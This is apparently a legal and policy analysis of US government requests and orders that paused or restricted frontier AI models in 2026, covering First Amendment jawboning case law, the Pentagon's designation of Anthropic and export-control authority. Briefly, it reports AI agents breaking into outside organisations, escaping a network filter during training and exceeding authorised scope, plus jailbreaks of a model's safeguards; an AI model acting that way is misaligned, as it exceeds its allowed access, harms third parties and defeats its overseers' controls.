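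These models are only a rough guide to AI. In them, a law has to pass before anything is compulsory, but the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic the day after Amazon's warning. Fleckinger and Glachant also assume that the regulator wants what is best for society and knows how much good each target would do, but in June neither side knew how much harm a pause would prevent.

### A grave warning or a bluff?

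Officials sometimes cannot show a company what worries them, because doing so would reveal an intelligence source or a method of spying. The company then cannot tell from the request whether the danger is grave or the officials are bluffing.

Suppose the developer in the original example thinks the warning is equally likely to be grave or a bluff. Officials will follow a refusal with an order 90% of the time if the warning is grave and 10% of the time if it is a bluff. Without the evidence, the developer can only estimate a 50% chance of an order, which is exactly its break-even point. If it could see the evidence, it would pause for a grave warning and refuse a bluff. It would lose an average of 25.2 units by refusing the grave warning and 2.8 by refusing the bluff, compared with 14 by pausing. Secrecy can therefore lead a company to reject a serious warning or to give up a product unnecessarily.

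If officials show a company no evidence, it might conclude that they probably have none, since they would want to show good evidence. That reasoning works in ordinary disputes, but not when the evidence is classified. The suspicion of Chinese access to Mythos may be an example. Albergotti reported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it with the company.

Vagueness can still help officials get what they want. Lyon and Maxwell found that an industry may do more when it doesn't know how determined its opponents are, because it wants to satisfy even the most determined. A cautious AI company might agree to a pause for the same reason. But this is unlikely to work for long, because a company that pauses and later learns that the danger was minor will probably discount the next warning, even if it is real.

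Officials could avoid some of this by showing the evidence to company employees with security clearances, or to an outside expert whom both sides trust. Officials also depend on companies to share evidence. Nolan reported that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI developers from being open with the government about their models. If developers share less, officials will have to rely more on intelligence and on warnings from competitors, which are harder for the accused company to check.

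### Pauses that developers began themselves

Segerson (2020), in *Mandatory vs. Voluntary Food Safety Approaches*, treats commitments that firms make without government prompting as a separate category. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in this way in August and September 2026, acting on evidence from their own systems.

In July, OpenAI found that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then paused part of its latest models' training for two weeks. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) stayed on hold until 28 August.

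Anthropic had a similar problem when its models breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites.

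Companies may believe their own evidence and not the government's, since they have better access to it. OpenAI could study its agents' records in full, whereas Anthropic had to guess at part of the government's case. But the damage in OpenAI's case was also harder to dismiss, because the agents had already broken into other organisations, while nobody has publicly documented an attack that used the Fable 5 jailbreak.

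But the pauses were also less disruptive. The companies chose what to stop and when to start again, and they mostly stopped training and testing, so customers kept the products they were using. The companies may also have been thinking about regulation. In Fleckinger and Glachant's model, firms clean up early partly because the regulator then has less reason to push for a law. Both companies faced growing political pressure that summer, though it is only a guess that this influenced them.

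Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that even a company's own evidence may not be enough to make it pause. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could therefore believe a model was dangerous and still continue because a rival was close behind.

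OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October, is the best evidence that developers will sometimes hold back a model over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. However, a model that exceeds its instructions is hard to sell, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back as well as a safety reason. Anthropic had no such commercial reason to withdraw Fable 5, which worked well for most customers. Any danger came from what a few of them might do with it.

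## When does a voluntary request become unlawful pressure?

US officials may ask a developer to pause a model, and may argue with the developer or criticise it in public, but they violate the First Amendment if they use threats to suppress protected speech. On the reported facts, the 90-minute demand to Anthropic looks coercive and the request to OpenAI much less so. No court has decided whether offering an AI model to the public is speech. If it isn't, even a coercive request would not violate the First Amendment.

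### Bantam Books, Vullo and Murthy

Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private party "jawboning". The leading case is Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963). A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people. It reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and police officers later visited them. One distributor stopped selling the listed books, and four publishers sued.

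The publishers won *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) even though the commission had no power to punish anyone. The U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) that the distributor had reasonably understood the commission's notices as a threat, so its compliance "was not voluntary". *Bantam* still allows officials to give genuine advice on how to obey the law, but it does not settle how to tell such advice from a threat when officials use polite language.

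Vullo concerned a regulator with far more power. Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services. JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment ruling* (2024) notes that she could investigate insurers and refer them for prosecution. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that she told the insurance market Lloyd's of London she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups, according to the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2024).

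The Court held unanimously that such a bargain, if it happened as the NRA alleged, would violate the First Amendment. Vullo could pursue real insurance violations, but she could not use that power to punish the NRA's advocacy. The Court left lower courts to decide whether Vullo was immune from paying damages.

In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the right to bring a case. They had not shown that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, caused the removals, or that the same thing would probably happen to them again. The Court therefore did not decide whether the officials had coerced the platforms.

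### Four factors

Several federal appeals courts consider four factors, which the Congressional Research Service (2024) lists in a note on these cases:

- the official's word choice and tone;
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient;
- whether the recipient perceived a threat;
- whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

The list of factors is not exhaustive, and courts look at all the circumstances. In Vullo, Justice Sotomayor wrote that people are less likely to feel free to ignore an official with greater and more direct authority, the ABA Journal reported. Justice Gorsuch considered the factors only "guideposts", according to SCOTUSblog. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* argues that the decision left the boundary unclear.

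The table applies the factors to the two requests of June 2026.

| Factor | Demand to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and tone | Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline to take two models down. Officials describe hours of begging. | Officials asked for a launch limited to approved partners. In one account, Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned OpenAI not to proceed without more agencies' approval. |
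| Authority | Lutnick, whose department runs export controls, took part in the calls. | The two White House offices that asked do not run export controls, but Lutnick's department does. |
| Perceived threat | A person close to Anthropic said officials threatened export controls that day. The company still kept the models online until the order. | OpenAI agreed and objected publicly to the government choosing customers. It did not publicly describe a threat. |
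| Adverse consequences | The White House says it had threatened export controls weeks earlier. Anthropic's side dates the first threat to 12 June. | Nobody has reported an explicit threat. Lutnick had restricted Anthropic's models 12 days before he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive. |

The demand to Anthropic scores high on authority and adverse consequences, because both sides say that officials had threatened export controls by the end of 12 June. It is less clear whether the threat came before the binding letter, or in the same calls as the deadline. Anthropic's refusal is some evidence that it felt free to say no, but it shouldn't decide the matter, because a company can refuse despite a real threat. Under Vullo, a court asks whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct as a threat.

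The government's best defence is that it threatened only to do what was needed to address the danger. Vullo allegedly offered to overlook one problem in return for action on another. On 12 June, officials wanted Anthropic to stop public access to Fable 5, which they considered dangerous, and their order restricted access to that same model. The case would look much more like Vullo's if they had offered to leave Fable 5 alone in return for Anthropic dropping a lawsuit.

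The argument that officials coerced OpenAI depends mostly on context. Under Bantam, a threat can be implicit, and any developer would have had the Fable 5 order in mind that week. But nothing Lutnick said to OpenAI created that context. If his earlier order were enough to make his later requests coercive, the Commerce Department could hardly make a voluntary request of any developer. The reported warning not to proceed is better evidence of pressure, though it comes from a single secondhand account that mentions no penalty.

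### Is offering a model protected speech?

The closest precedent is a 1990s dispute over encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, but export rules required him to get a licence first. A federal judge ruled that his code was speech, according to the news outlet SAN. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the restrictions were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The rehearing never finished because regulators had loosened the rules, so the case produced no final appellate ruling.

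Bernstein wanted to publish code that people could read, but the trained part of an AI model is its weights, numbers that nobody reads for their meaning. SAN cites Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, who sees no reason to automatically protect the distribution of weights, unlike that of research papers and human-readable source code.

Fable 5 is a still harder case because Anthropic did not distribute its weights; users sent requests to the company's servers and received answers. Anthropic would have to argue that those answers are its speech, or that its choices about what the model may output resemble an editor's. Herrera and Nolan reported doubts about whether the June order could survive First Amendment scrutiny, since earlier decisions had protected published code. A company that lost access to Fable 5 sued over the order, but SAN reports that the company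 argued only about what export law covers.

Civil-liberties groups have argued that forcing Claude to express ideas Anthropic rejects would be compelled speech. That argument is about changing what a model says, so it applies better to a demand to remove safeguards than to a demand to withdraw a model. Anthropic won a First Amendment case against the Pentagon in August 2026, but on other grounds. EFF's *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) notes that the judge did not decide whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are protected speech.

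### Does a security purpose change the result?

The Rhode Island commission said it was protecting children, but a good purpose does not by itself excuse coercion. A security purpose can still matter, because it can show that officials wanted to stop cyberattacks and did not care about the content of the model's output. It also makes judges more reluctant to question the government's judgment.

Courts have differed in how reluctant they are to intervene. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend a Pentagon measure against Anthropic. It weighed one company's financial loss against having judges manage military technology in wartime, and called the company's risk "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

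In California, Judge Rita Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on security but checked whether they had acted as if the danger were real. A judge could apply the same test to Fable 5. The government acted within about a day of Amazon's warning, which suggests genuine alarm, but it had left Fable 5 online after the UK's AI Security Institute got past the model's safeguards for single exchanges.

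### Who could sue after a company complies?

A developer that complies can point to lost sales, but it may not want to sue a government that will review its next model. If it did sue, it would also have to explain why it agreed, and a government lawyer would quote OpenAI's public reasons for its limited launch.

Others can sometimes sue in the pressured company's place. The publishers sued in Bantam even though the commission had written to distributors, and the NRA could sue over pressure on insurers. A business that OpenAI shut out of the GPT-5.6 preview could try to do the same. It could cite Altman's "customer by customer" remark, which is more direct evidence than the users had in Murthy. But OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for a phased release, so the business would have to show that OpenAI would have served it without the government's request.

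Even with that proof, the pressure on the business might end before a court could stop it. The preview lasted 13 days, and a plaintiff seeking an injunction must show that harm is likely to happen again. Short pauses are therefore the hardest to challenge, though they also do developers the least damage.

Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a company can challenge an agency decision without claiming a speech violation, but generally only once the decision is final. A request that the company is legally free to refuse probably isn't final. In her August ruling, Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims against five agencies, including the Commerce Department, because the record did not show that their steps to stop using Anthropic's products were final.

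### The Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation

Retaliation is a separate First Amendment claim. It concerns a penalty that officials impose because of something a person said, whether or not they asked for anything first. The fullest application to an AI developer is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Lin issued on 27 August. The plaintiff must show that:

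- it engaged in protected activity;
- the government's action would discourage an ordinary person from continuing;
- the protected activity was a substantial motive for the action.

The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without that motive, not just that it could have.

The case came from the dispute over military contracts. The Pentagon had been using Claude for sensitive work and had awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous warfare and thought existing law did not address the surveillance that AI made possible.

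On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might compel its services under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. This threat came from an official and included a deadline and specific penalties, so it was much clearer than anything reported about the June calls.

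Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Anthropic sued on 9 March. It feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and more than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns.

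Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 also covers supply chain risks, but challenges under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designation in two courts, which disagreed with each other.

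### Why the courts disagreed

Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and struck down the Section 3252 designation in August. She found unlawful retaliation and violations of due process and the statute. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that the government's lawyers stressed at a July hearing that AI models are enormous and opaque. But they conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque model, which left only the claim that the Pentagon couldn't trust the company.

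Lin concluded that this distrust came from Anthropic's public criticism. Claude's restrictions had been in place for two years while officials praised Claude, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The memo that justified the designation included a complaint about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The memo's author emailed Amodei a day after the formal designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

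The government argued that the case was about a contract, not speech. Lin responded by citing Vullo, in which the Supreme Court refused to treat an attack on business relationships as unrelated to expression. But she ruled against Anthropic on its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers.

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its advocacy. The majority also worried that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training, and that a defence system might then fail to respond when needed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court relied partly on tasks Claude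 had refused, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* explains that the majority required no hostile intent, so the Pentagon could use the law against other domestic suppliers that limit how it uses their products.

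For now, Lin's permanent injunction protects Anthropic from the broader measures, but the FASCSA designation still keeps it out of covered defence work. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panels that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

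The two rulings mainly conflict over whether officials punished Anthropic for refusing or for explaining its refusal in public. If a developer quietly declines a pause, officials who penalise it can say they were responding to its conduct. A developer that publicly criticises the request has a clearer claim to protection, but may also anger officials more. However, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning may carry less weight outside procurement, because the Pentagon was choosing its own suppliers, whereas the June order restricted Anthropic's sales to everyone else.

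### Was the June order retaliation?

In June, Sacks stated the administration's position that the two matters were unrelated. No court has ruled on this, because Anthropic did not sue over the export controls.

Several facts support Sacks. Amazon's warning was a new reason to act, and officials asked OpenAI to limit a comparable model two weeks later. Relations had also improved since the winter. Lin's order records that Amodei and senior White House officials had "productive and constructive" talks about Mythos in April.

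Other facts could raise a suspicion of retaliation. On 12 June Anthropic was still suing the government in two courts, which is protected activity. Officials complained about the company's attitude as well as its safeguards, though the complaint about attitude could reflect a real fear that Anthropic would not fix a dangerous flaw. In the Pentagon case, Lin had a memo that listed public criticism as a reason for the penalty. The public evidence about June includes nothing comparable, so a retaliation claim over Fable 5 would be considerably weaker.

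### The case for informal requests

Officials need to be able to talk to companies without going to court each time, and a request can do less damage than an order. The request about the telecommunications company affected one customer, whereas the June order led Anthropic to disconnect everyone.

Requests are also easier to undo than orders. OpenAI's limited preview ended without anyone lifting a legal restriction, while Lutnick needed two letters and a new risk evaluation to end the controls on Anthropic. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of requests, because officials tend to issue orders after a company has already refused.

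The main objection to voluntary requests is that they escape judicial review. The Rhode Island commission's lists worried the Supreme Court partly because no judge supervised them. An AI pause requested by phone may leave a judge even less to examine, because no law requires officials to write anything down if the developer agrees. Customers may never learn why they lost access. By contrast, Lin had four pages of the Pentagon's reasons to test because the law required officials to put them in writing.

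Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, warns that the government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts protected expression at risk. That makes an informal request harder to refuse, because the company cannot tell what officials might lawfully do next. Officials could partly address this concern by confirming each request in writing within a day or so, with the reason, an end date and a statement that the company may refuse. This would take little time, and a court could later compare the request with what officials did after the company refused.

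## Did the government have the legal power to restrict Fable 5?

The government probably had less power to restrict Fable 5 than Commerce Secretary Lutnick used. Export law gives his department a good claim to control copies of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Its claim to control who may send the model questions is much weaker, and Anthropic took Fable 5 offline because of that second claim. No court has ruled on either claim, because the customer that sued dropped its case after the model came back online.

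### How an "is informed" letter works

A company usually checks a published list to find out whether its product needs an export licence. With an "is informed" letter, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) instead tells one company privately that a named item now needs a licence. If the company then exports the item without one, it risks criminal and civil penalties.

BIS can do this within hours because the law requires so little beforehand. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the licence requirement applies at once, without the public comment period that normally precedes a federal rule. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences but do not have to sign off on these letters, according to BIS head Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony, reported by S&P Global. Anthropic could have applied for a licence,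 but under the rule Lutnick cited, BIS starts from a presumption of refusal.

Earlier letters were much narrower. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department had used them fairly regularly for shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, when specific buyers might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. Nvidia received such letters in 2025, according to HSF Kramer. A chip company can comply by holding back some shipments. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic covered every foreign national, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented application of export law because it targeted the mere use of a model.

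### The military-intelligence rule

Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The first, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, is part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. The second, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes those regulations.

The first provision, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets BIS tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of a "military-intelligence end use" in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few other countries, such as Iran and North Korea. Canada and Britain are not on the list, but Lutnick's order covered their citizens.

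The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion. A customer in Toronto could pass access on to the Chinese military, so an export to Canada can carry the risk the rule describes. Lutnick relied on this kind of risk when he wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The argument is reasonable for anonymous accounts and resellers, but much harder to apply to Anthropic's foreign employees or to the UK's AI Security Institute, which lost access while it was testing the models.

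The definition of a military-intelligence end use is another problem. It covers developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed weapons and military equipment in support of a military intelligence organisation. If a Chinese military hacker used Fable 5 to break into an American bank, that would seem to fall outside the definition unless the work involved something on those lists. Harvard Law Review points out that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

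On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the factual basis of the risk (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They also asked whether officials had requested a voluntary pause first, and if so, when.

### The emerging-technology power

The second provision seems at first to fit an "is informed" letter well. It lets the Commerce Secretary impose interim controls on emerging technology, and it cites, as an example, informing a person that a licence is required. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

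However, the power applies only to technology that the government has already identified through a regular interagency process. The statute, as published on FindLaw, requires that process to include a public comment period. Kessler's testimony that the Fable 5 controls had no interagency review therefore doesn't settle whether they were legal. BIS may not need other agencies' approval to send a letter, but under this provision it does need an earlier finding that the technology qualifies.

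The House members asked whether the department had followed that process. They cited the wrong paragraph, but the requirement exists. The government could reply that an earlier process had identified a broader class of AI technology that includes Fable 5, but neither Reuters nor Harvard Law Review mentions one in describing Lutnick's letter. If there was no such process, the failure to follow it is probably the clearest legal defect in the order, though the government could fix this for future models by going through the process.

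The same section has two further limits. When deciding how strict a control should be, the Secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. That requirement is hard to reconcile with a single rule that covers both Canadian programmers and Russian spies. The Secretary also may not use the section to control anything protected by 50 U.S.C. 1702(b), which includes the Berman Amendment, a ban on restricting "informational materials". Lutnick brought that limit into this case by citing section 4817, although Harvard Law Review treats the Berman Amendment as a limit on sanctions law that the EAR lack. The amendment would help Anthropic only if a court accepted that the model or its answers are informational materials.

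### Who receives an export?

Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 734.13 Export* says that an export includes shipping or transmitting an item out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, and is known as a deemed export. Lawful permanent residents are not considered foreign under this rule, so it did not affect Anthropic engineers with green cards.

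The strength of the government's case depends on what each person receives:

| Person | What the person receives | Is it an export? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee in the United States who works with the weights | The model itself | Probably a deemed export |
| Foreign user in the United States | Answers | Only if the answers release controlled technology or source code |
| User abroad | Answers | Only if the answers are controlled items, or if using the model counts as sending it abroad |
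| American user in the United States | Answers | No |

The government's legal case is strongest for the first row, the weights, because they are the technology itself. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. But Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users and could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Lutnick later exempted Anthropic's foreign employees for Mythos 5 while the wider controls were still in force.

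For users, the question is whether an answer from Fable 5 "releases" technology or source code. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists two ways to do so: letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, and exchanging technology or source code with a foreign person orally or in writing. A prompt and a reply are certainly a written exchange, but the user doesn't see Fable 5's weights, design or source code, so the exchange does not seem to reveal the model's technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it reveals nothing.

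### Cloud services and object code

BIS had considered a similar question about cloud computing, where customers use a company's computers over the internet. In a January 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. Timewell, which quotes the opinion, adds that the provider does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. DeButts (2014) lists the opinion as one of three BIS opinions on cloud services.

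The government can distinguish the 2009 opinion from the Fable 5 case because customers who rent computing power typically bring their own software, while Anthropic supplies the capability that worried officials. The third opinion, from BIS (2014), is closer to the Fable 5 case. It concerned a cloud-based store whose customers used complete applications online without downloading them, and according to Timewell, BIS took the same position as in 2009. Those applications were presumably less dangerous than Fable 5, but a product's danger does not determine whether a company has exported it.

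The 2009 opinion left BIS one way to restrict a cloud service. A provider can break a separate rule if it knows its service will directly assist certain prohibited activities. BIS explained that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. The rule might therefore cover a provider that ignores strong signs that a customer is a foreign weapons programme, but it would not justify cutting off millions of customers because one of them might be such a programme.

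Harvard Law Review also compares model access to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot easily read. Giving object code to a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, giving a foreign person access to a model should not count as a deemed export just because they might learn about the model from its answers. The object code exclusion applies only inside the United States, so a company that sends object code abroad can still be exporting software. For users abroad, Anthropic's better argument is that it does not send them a copy of Fable 5 in any form.

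### The government's best arguments

Loveless (2026) sets out the general case for the order in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. She writes that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern capabilities with both civilian and military uses, such as a leading AI model. The law's purpose supports the government here. A foreign spy agency that can use Fable 5 whenever it likes may not care that the weights are in an American data centre. Reddie (2026) similarly observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that people can now access a capability across borders without possessing the technology. But the law's text may not fully achieve its purpose.

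The government's argument fits the legal text better when it relies on distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. If enough answers let a foreign laboratory reproduce much of Fable 5's ability, the government can argue that Anthropic is releasing its technology piece by piece. Anthropic would find this awkward to deny, because it has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models this way. Still, a lawyer who asks Fable 5 to check a contract obtains almost nothing that could help copy it. Distillation is a reason to restrict customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, but not to ban every foreign user.

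Rozenshtein suggests instead that the controlled technology could be Fable 5's answers, rather than the model. The EAR define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable 5 gives a foreign user instructions for building such an item, that answer could be an export. This avoids the problem of release, since the user plainly receives the answer.

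This is the government's best theory, but it supports a narrower order than the one Lutnick issued, because most of Fable 5's answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick restricted the models by name without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items those answers would help develop. Officials were also worried about answers that did not exist yet. Rozenshtein concludes that the government would therefore have to defend the total ban as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop the dangerous answers. The legal case would then depend on the disputed evidence about Amazon's jailbreak.

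Some of that evidence fits the theory poorly. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) confirmed that published technology and software are outside the EAR, so an answer that only repeats a publicly catalogued flaw would be hard to control. An exploit for one of the flaws that Amazon's researchers planted in new code would be a better example for the government, because those flaws were not public.

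Harvard Law Review suggests the exception for published software might also exempt Fable 5 as a whole. That seems doubtful, because the 2016 rule treats software as published when the public can get it without restrictions on redistributing it, and Anthropic never released the weights. The exception fits open models much better, since their developers post the weights for anyone to download.

The House of Representatives also seems to have doubted that existing law covers remote use. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users who reach controlled American technology over the internet. Rozenshtein takes the vote as a sign that the government lacked the power. A court could give the vote some weight, but legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power officials already have.

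### Could another law have supported the order?

The Commerce Department could have tried to put Fable 5 on its published control list. A Biden administration rule had created a category for model weights, but the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. Even if the category had survived, listing the weights would not have settled whether answering a prompt exports them.

The Treasury Department's sanctions on Russia go further in one respect, because they already cover some cloud-based services. But they were issued under a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which covers many kinds of transaction and not just exports. The Berman Amendment limits these sanctions, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. Harvard Law Review also finds an existing emergency order on communications technology a poor fit,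 because it was designed for foreign products coming into the United States.

### From foreign nationals to everyone

The order did not stop Anthropic from serving Americans, but the company could not tell them apart from foreign nationals in real time. A user's internet address can suggest their location but not their citizenship, so it would not distinguish a French citizen in Chicago from an American there.

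Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that companies had built the models into internal tools, sales platforms and automated agents. A foreign employee could use one of these without logging in to Anthropic's service. To serve only permitted users, Anthropic would have needed its business customers to check the nationality of their staff, and perhaps of their customers.

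The company had little reason to have prepared to check users' nationality, because BIS had told cloud providers for 17 years that they did not need to ask about it. With penalties threatened for any mistake, shutting down completely was the safe way to comply that evening.

### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington (*Legion Legaltech v. United States*). Lutnick was among the defendants, but Anthropic was not a party.

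Legion was a good plaintiff because it had built its product with Fable 5 and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Those developers were among the people the order itself barred from using the model. A business with only American staff would have lost access because Anthropic couldn't separate its users, so the government could have blamed Anthropic for the loss.

MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Legion argued the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA, and that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5. Legion disputed that using a model over the internet amounts to a release, and argued that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. In its complaint, Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and said it could not win back ground lost to competitors during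 the suspension. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block while the case continued.

"Existential" was probably an exaggeration, since Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models were still available. But to get a temporary block, Legion needed to show harm that money could not repair later, and losing ground in a fast-moving market is a plausible example.

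Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Shutzer, one of its lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The government never had to defend its theory in court, but it did not abandon it. When he withdrew the controls, Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed a licence for any "deemed export" of the models, wording that still implies the department can license access.

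### How much can a court review?

Even if the case had continued, Legion would have faced a serious obstacle. Companies usually challenge federal decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act, but Section 4821, reproduced in govinfo's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, exempts most export control decisions from the act's public comment requirements and its provisions on judicial review.

An earlier export statute had a similar exemption. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that licensing decisions under that statute were final and unreviewable.

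A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution, or that officials acted entirely outside the powers Congress gave them. The second claim is hard to win, and a judge who found Lutnick's reading of "release" merely unconvincing might let it stand. The missing identification process could be a stronger basis for a challenge, because Congress made that process a condition in the statute. A plaintiff could also argue that the exemption protects only decisions made "under" the export law, which would not include an order that the law never authorised.

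The government has a strong advantage in bargaining with a developer because an order based on doubtful law can still keep a model offline for weeks. A developer that expects to win eventually may lose more by waiting than by settling.

### The encryption dispute of the 1990s

In Daniel Bernstein's encryption case, officials also gave up a restriction before the courts had finally decided whether it was lawful. The government used to class strong encryption as a munition, so Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer to publish his program online. After Bernstein's first court victory, President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's less restrictive list in November 1996, SAN reports. An appeals panel also ruled for Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion and the case ended without a final appellate ruling.

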